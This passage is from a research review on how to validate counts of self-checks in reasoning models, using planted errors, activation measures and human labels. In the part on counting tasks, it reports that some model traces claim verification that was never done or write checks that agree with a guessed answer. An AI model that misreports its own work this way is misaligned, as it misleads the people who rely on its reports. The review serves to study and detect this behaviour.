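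Correct responses from reasoning models usually had larger jumps than incorrect ones, and the difference was greater in mathematics and science than in subjects such as history and law. But the measure often predicted correctness no better than a preference for shorter responses. On GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, it had a higher AUC than token count in 5 of 15 comparisons using reasoning models, tied in 2 and did worse in 8. It still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B responses of similar length, so it captures more than length.

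Furuya and Tanimura also tried to raise and lower the measure. It rose when they turned on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode and fell when they put part of a worked solution in the prompt. Fine-tuning the model on the solutions to the test problems lowered it steadily while accuracy improved slightly. One would expect these results if the measure tracks how much the model has to work out for itself. But each change also altered the text the model wrote, and different text produces different activations. Fine-tuning can also change the overall scale of the activations, which would affect a measure based on raw distances.

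Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, study the shape of the path instead. Their main measure, directness, is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the distance traveled:

D = ‖h_T − h_0‖ / Σ_t ‖h_t − h_(t−1)‖

Directness is the straight-line distance from a path's start to its end, divided by the path's length. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north has walked 7 km but is 5 km from the start, so the directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. Long paths tend to have low directness whatever the traveler is doing, and harder problems produce longer traces. A raw comparison would therefore make the model's path seem to wander more on harder problems, even if the paths differed only in length.

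Correcting for length reversed this result. For six reasoning models on programming problems, the typical correlation between difficulty and directness rose from −0.73 to +0.41. The table compares the corrected figures with those for similar models without reasoning training.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
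| Logical satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Reasoning training is thus associated with a clearly different path only in programming. Anyone who compares written checks with an internal measure should make the same correction for trace length. Otherwise the two could appear related only because longer traces contain more checks and can also change the internal measure automatically.

Gjølbye and colleagues compared their measure with written behaviors. Three LLM judges labeled every sentence in the programming traces for changes of strategy, expressions of uncertainty, verification and three other behaviors. In the four models distilled from R1, changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty best accounted for the link between difficulty and directness. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, verification was the strongest correlate, and expressions of uncertainty showed no such effect.

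Some counted behaviors therefore have an internal correlate, but not the same one in every model. It is also unknown whether the path influences the text or the text influences the path, because a sentence that changes strategy could itself bend or straighten the path. The researchers tried to alter the path by adding or subtracting a direction linked to difficulty, but stronger steering did not produce correspondingly larger changes.

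Internal measures are also proxies for checking and effort. The deep-thinking ratio depends on a chosen threshold, and lowering that threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 weakened the ratio's relation to accuracy in the researchers' test. Distances between activations can reflect a change of topic or phrasing as well as a difficult inference. None of these measures identifies a check, so a high value in a passage that begins with "wait" would not show that the model was checking anything.

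### Is the reasoning mainly latent?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* argues more broadly that researchers should mainly study the path of the activations and treat the text as only a partial view of it. The paper compares this position with two rival views, that the text itself carries the reasoning and that most gains come from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

Some of the evidence for the latent position comes from probes, which can recover an accurate description of a situation from a model's activations even when its output is biased. Probes can also often predict whether an answer is right before the model has finished writing it. The paper rightly treats these findings as only suggestive. Its best evidence comes from interventions. Steering a few features can improve reasoning without a written trace, and models built to reason in activations can outperform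 written reasoning on some tasks that require backtracking.

There is also substantial evidence that traces help by giving models extra computation. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit of a trace when meaningless filler replaces its content. The paper argues that extra computation can't explain why changing particular activations has such specific effects, but it acknowledges that many of the latent-reasoning experiments did not hold the amount of computation constant.

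The strongest argument in defense of the reasoning text is that some tasks can't be done without it. The paper accepts this for systems designed so that the answer must follow from written steps, and treats them as special cases. But long calculations in an ordinary transformer are arguably another such case, because they have to pass through the text. The arithmetic traces of Kudo and colleagues fit this argument, since the answer formed as the model wrote.

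By the paper's own account, its position would weaken if, with equal computation, text changes repeatedly had more effect than activation changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's text edits redirected the answer more often than their activation replacements, but their lookup tasks gave the model no way to reach the answer except through the text, so these could also count as special cases under the paper's position.

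The evidence supports the latent position better for some tasks than for others, and latent and written reasoning are not always clearly separate. In the Countdown model, attention heads inside the network compare the target with a result the model has just written in its trace. Disabling the heads breaks the check, and changing the written result would presumably change the verdict.

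## How to validate a count

Lee and colleagues could locate and disable a check because their Countdown model does one task and writes every verdict in the same form. Most claims about checking concern general models, and many are comparative. If model A's traces contain more checks than model B's, A may verify more, but it may also just use "wait" more often, write longer traces, have more difficulty with the problems, or write checks that never catch anything. Researchers can test these explanations one at a time, starting with the easiest to test.

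### Check the labels against human readers

The difference between the two models' counts might come from the counting method. To find out, people read a random sample of sentences from both models and mark the checks, without knowing which model wrote each sentence or what the software counted. Precision is the share of counted sentences that really are checks. Recall is the share of real checks that the software counted.

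Suppose 1,000 sentences contain 100 working checks, meaning checks that would expose an error if there were one. A keyword list flags 150 sentences, and 60 of them are working checks. Precision is 60/150, or 40%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. The count is half as large again as the true number, yet the list misses 40 checks. If both rates are known, they can correct the count:

working checks = count × precision / recall = 150 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 100

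Human readers can tell a written check from an ordinary sentence, but they usually can't tell whether the check works. Their labels are therefore enough to measure precision and recall for written checks, but measuring them for working checks requires the later tests.

Both rates can differ between models, which can reverse a comparison. In the invented example below, model A checks its results briefly ("5 crossings carry only 40 cars"), while model B announces its checks and also uses "wait" as filler.

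| Per 1,000 sentences | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Working checks | 100 | 60 |
| Working checks the list finds | 30 | 48 |
| Other sentences the list flags | 20 | 72 |
| Count | 50 | 120 |
| Precision | 60% | 40% |
| Recall | 30% | 80% |

Judging by the count, B verifies more than twice as much as A, but A writes more working checks. Correcting both counts with the 40% and 60% from the earlier example would give 33 for A and 80 for B, which is still the wrong order. Precision and recall therefore have to be measured separately for each model.

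A change in style alone can cut a count by about half. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, had another model paraphrase reasoning traces and compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning was the same. About 15% of sentences in the ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with about 7% in the paraphrases.

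LLM judges make such errors too. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) compared a judge with human labels on three sets of problems. The judge's precision was 95% to 100%, but its recall was 76% on one set and 61% on another. If recall differed that much between two models, one could appear to reflect about a quarter more than the other even if both reflected equally often.

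A should also stay ahead when the word list changes. Kou and colleagues re-ran several published measures, including a list of ten words, a list of seven and a set of five case-sensitive patterns. One published dictionary of hesitation words doesn't contain "wait".

### Compare the models on the same problems

Differences in length, position and difficulty could also explain A's higher count. Both models should attempt the same problems several times, and the researchers should report checks per problem as well as per 1,000 tokens. If A leads on only one of these measures, the length of its traces may explain the difference.

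To control for position, researchers can count the checks before the first candidate answer separately from those after it. If all of A's extra checks come after that answer, A may only be repeating itself.

Difficulty is harder to control. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) finds that reflection words become more frequent as problems get more complex, in GPT-OSS and Qwen3 as well as in distilled models. Even identical problems can be harder for a weaker model, which might write more checks for that reason alone. It helps to report counts separately for problems that both models nearly always solve and problems that both often fail.

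### Plant an error

Even if a count passes these tests, the counted checks might not catch any errors. The most direct way to find out is to insert a known error into a trace, let the model continue, and see whether it catches the error.

Researchers at Essential AI altered worked solutions so that they led to wrong answers, added "Wait," at the end, and had a model continue. They tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2 on six sets of problems covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In 231 of the 240 combinations of version and problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. When the wrong solutions were the model's own, it recovered from at least one in 154 combinations.

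Recovering at least once is easy to achieve, since one of the sets contains 8,223 altered solutions. The trend over training is more informative. Accuracy on the planted errors rose with the amount of training on all six sets, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.84. On the models' own errors, written reflection rose more consistently than accuracy did. For GSM8K, the correlation with training was 0.75 for reflection and 0.26 for accuracy. Part of this gap probably arose because the researchers kept only questions that every model version of the same size had answered incorrectly.

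They also compared three endings: no added text, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". If e is the share of responses to "Wait," that explicitly acknowledge an error, then accuracy came close to

accuracy = e × a_told + (1 − e) × a_none

Here a_told is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and a_none is the share of correct answers without explicit reflection when there was no added text. When the model acknowledged an error after "Wait,", it was about as accurate as when the added text stated that there was one. This is good evidence that acknowledging the error is associated with fixing it. But every solution in the comparison contained an error, so a model that always claimed to have made a mistake would have appeared able to detect errors.

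A planted-error test therefore needs clean traces too. Lee and colleagues' Countdown model shows why. With its checking heads disabled, it rejected nearly every solution, right or wrong. A test that used only wrong solutions would give this broken checker a nearly perfect score. A fairer measure is

net detection = share of wrong results rejected − share of right results rejected

The disabled model would score close to zero. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) includes clean reasoning among its test cases for this purpose, and finds that models have the most trouble detecting omitted steps. The type of error also matters in mathematics. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of disturbance into the reasoning of 13 models. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the disturbance was an arithmetic error, and large models lost much less. With unit conversion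 errors, mid-sized models still lost more than 5%. A ranking of two models based on one kind of error might not hold for another.

### Recovery without a check

A right answer after a planted error does not show that a written check caught the error. Essential AI's researchers counted every such answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned a mistake. But the model may have ignored the solution containing the error and started again from the question. Jia and Mu call this silent bypass, and their judge found it in 94.5% of Gemma's continuations on GSM8K.

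The researchers first classified continuations by keyword, counting one as a self-correction if it contained words such as "wait" or "actually". This method put the bypass rate on GSM8K at only 41%, and it missed cases there where the model reached the right answer without any marker. On exam questions, some of the keywords were in the text the researchers had planted. The judge that replaced this method was sensitive to its instructions, as described earlier. The label for whether the model followed the error to a wrong answer was much more stable, and two human readers agreed on it for all 500 continuations they examined.

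Researchers can distinguish recoveries that depend on the written check from those that bypass it by testing the model on the same planted errors with and without the check. If the model recovers from 80 of 100 errors when it can write the check and from 65 when researchers suppress it, the check accounts for about 15 of the 80 recoveries.

### Planted errors in reasoning models

Von Recum and colleagues ran the largest test on reasoning models. They altered the traces of nine open models in seven ways, at five points in each trace, and had each model continue each of its own altered traces eight times. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step from another model, while others introduced a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer on nearly all problems. But the test used only problems that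 every model could solve, so it provides little evidence about errors on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

Expressions of doubt increased after every kind of insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. The increase was smallest after harmless insertions, so doubt depends partly on what has gone wrong. But it can also follow a correct step, as when a model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" after one was inserted and carried on. Traces that ended correctly contained only slightly more doubt than the others.

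One of the paper's examples also shows that planted errors need to be checked. In the problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number that is 12 less than nine times N. The supposedly wrong step sets the new number equal to 500 + N and to 9N − 12, and both are correct. If many of the "wrong" steps were like this one, the high recovery rate for that condition would mean very little. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) sensibly used a second model to confirm that the errors planted in GSM8K solutions led to wrong answers.

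Jia and Mu make a comparison much like the one between A and B. On exam questions, planted errors led a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of R1 to a wrong answer 2.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for Gemma and 62.8% for Llama. They attribute the difference to the distilled model's stronger habit of checking its own work. However, they planted the errors in the explanation the distilled model writes after its reasoning trace. If the trace was still in the input, the model could have copied the right answer from it, which Gemma and Llama could not do. A fair comparison would plant the error at the same stage of each model's output and remove any other copy of the result.

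### Whose error it is

The same mistake can be easier or harder to catch depending on who appears to have made it. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the mistake and 28% when the mistake is in its own text, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or did slightly better with errors in their own text.

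Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so in these models the word evidently affects what the model writes next. A planted-error test that adds "Wait" therefore measures what a model can do when prompted, rather than how often it checks unprompted.

Models probably find it harder to catch their own errors than planted ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own than when it came from another model. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

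Planted errors test whether two models can catch the same mistakes, but they may overstate how often either model catches its own, so it makes sense to test with both kinds of error. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) built a separate test set to find out whether training had taught a model to correct errors in its own reasoning or only to write "fake" verification. The trained model corrected more errors than either the base model or a model trained only to generate solutions.

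A model might also notice the tampering and behave differently because of it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether someone had edited their traces. The models usually did only slightly better than chance with this warning, and no better than chance without it. A deliberate change in behavior is therefore an unlikely explanation for most results, but this doesn't rule out the change of mechanism that the Brown study's addition experiments suggest.

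### Equal checking, unequal detection

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They counted only actions that gather evidence, such as running a test, as verification, so a sentence announcing a check did not qualify. They found the point where each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state in a fresh copy of the environment, and ran the benchmark's official test on it. This let them compare the agent's own verdict with the test result.

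The agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions but detected only 61.43% of the wrong ones. When a check found no problem, the solution was correct only about half the time. The table shows results for three of the ten agents.

| Agent | Solutions checked | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 99.2% | 19.9% | 71.5% | 25.4% |
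| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% |

The share of solutions checked hardly distinguishes these agents. The detection rate does, but it ranks Qwen, the weakest of the three, first. Four in five of Qwen's first solutions fail, so its high detection rate more likely reflects more obvious mistakes than a better ability to find them. GPT-5.5 gets the easier tasks right on the first try, which leaves subtler errors to find. Giving every agent the same faulty solutions would test this explanation. The detection rates also depend on LLM judges, which matched human-reviewed labels in 77% to 87% of cases on a small set of 20 runs.

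### Alter the check, then look inside the model

A model that catches planted errors can check its work, but the sentence that looks like a check may only describe a correction the model would have made anyway. To test this, researchers can keep the planted error, change the check so that it wrongly confirms the result, and see how often the final answer changes. They should also make a similar change to an ordinary sentence of about the same length and position. If altering the check changes the answer more often, the check's content contributes to the answer, and general disruption doesn't explain the result.

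An internal measure can then test whether checks correspond to anything in the activations beyond their wording. A probe for checking should do better than a classifier given only the words in a passage, as the probes for other reasoning operations did. Jeong and colleagues also ran a harder test on passages containing words typical of a different operation, and their probe for Qwen3-8B still had an AUC of 0.919. A similar test would suit checks well, using passages where the model writes "wait" without checking anything and passages where it checks a result without any marker.

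Poor labels can make an internal measure look much better than it is. Jia and Mu's probe was 99.9% accurate with labels from the keyword rule but 75.0% accurate with labels from the judge, on the same activations. With the keyword labels, the probe had largely learned to recognize the type of text the researchers had inserted. On a smaller sample with human labels, a related probe detected silent bypass with 66.7% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "bypass".

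To support a claim about internal process, researchers would also have to disable the relevant part of the model and show that the model then catches fewer errors while its other abilities stay about the same.

### When the trace is hidden or summarized

Outside researchers can't do most of this with the leading commercial models. The companies' interfaces don't let users insert text into the model's reasoning, as Napa and colleagues note. The companies also withhold the raw traces, and some show a summary instead. A count made from a summary partly measures how the summarizer condenses text, since it might reduce five checks to one sentence or leave them out.

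Dai and Fan (2026) show in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* that the visible text may explain little of a model's counting. They asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. A model typically counts correctly up to some length and then fails abruptly. The median limit was 50 items. The task suits validation because the right answer is always known and a reader can see whether the text contains a count.

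Dai and Fan retrieved reasoning text from 117 model configurations and, with help from a language model, classified all 697 incorrect traces in their sample. In 434 of them (62%), the final answer could not be derived from the visible text. Some of these traces broke off early or contradicted the answer, so not all of them show pretended checking. In 57 of the 697, the model named a number before counting and then wrote checks that agreed with it, and in 47 it described verification without doing any. One model reported 36 items when there were 37, and wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count".

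In another 140 traces, the model kept recounting until it ran out of tokens. A count of checks would probably rank these traces among the most careful in the study, even though they failed.

Models also gave correct answers without completing a visible count. This happened in 30 of the 80 correct answers beyond a model's usual limit. One model stopped counting at 93 and then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was right. Dai and Fan conclude that the count was available without the written counting. However, some providers show only a summary of a hidden trace, so the model may have written out the count there. Separate results for models with raw traces would help distinguish these explanations.

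Researchers can still test a model with a hidden trace by putting an error in the user's message, a document or a tool's output and seeing whether the final answer repeats it. This measures how well the model checks other people's work, which may differ from how well it checks its own. For agents, they can use the method of Luo and colleagues, which depends on commands and their results, so it worked for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as well as for open models. Researchers can't use either method to count the checks in the hidden trace. For that, the developer would have to run the tests itself or give outside evaluators access.

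### Test the procedure on a known case

Before relying on these tests for a large model, researchers can try them on small models whose algorithm they understand. For example, net detection should identify which of two versions of the Countdown model has its checking heads disabled. Researchers can also train two models on traces with equally many checks, using correct verdicts in one set and random verdicts in the other. A procedure that can't tell such models apart is unlikely to work on harder cases, and one that can may still fail on a large model.

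Causal methods can disagree even when each works as intended. In Bogdan and colleagues' study, forced answering and resampling disagreed about how important calculations were. For a claim that model A verifies more than model B, planted errors are the most relevant test because they measure whether a model catches mistakes. If the other methods favor B, the researchers should report that and not average the results.

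Researchers should then repeat the comparison on other tasks and newer models, using the same definitions, instructions and thresholds. Otherwise A's advantage might be limited to one benchmark, or depend on choices they made after seeing the results.

### Cost and the strength of the claim

Full causal testing is expensive. Von Recum and colleagues generated about 2.9 million continuations. A comparison of two models needs far fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted errors per model is roughly

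n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing catch rates of 60% and 70% requires a sample size (n) of about 350 per model. Adding the same number of clean traces brings the total to about 700 continuations per model, which most research groups can run. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many. Researchers can limit resampling to the checks themselves, with perhaps 200 runs per check.

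How much validation a count needs depends on the claim. The claim that model A's traces contain more written checks than model B's requires accurate labels for both models and a comparison on the same problems. The claim that A catches more of its mistakes also requires planted errors, clean traces and a sample of each model's own errors. To show that A has an internal checking process that B lacks, researchers would need to intervene on the activations of both models, and failing to find the process in B would be weak evidence that it isn't there. A developer who only wants the model that catches more errors can measure error detection directly instead of counting checks.
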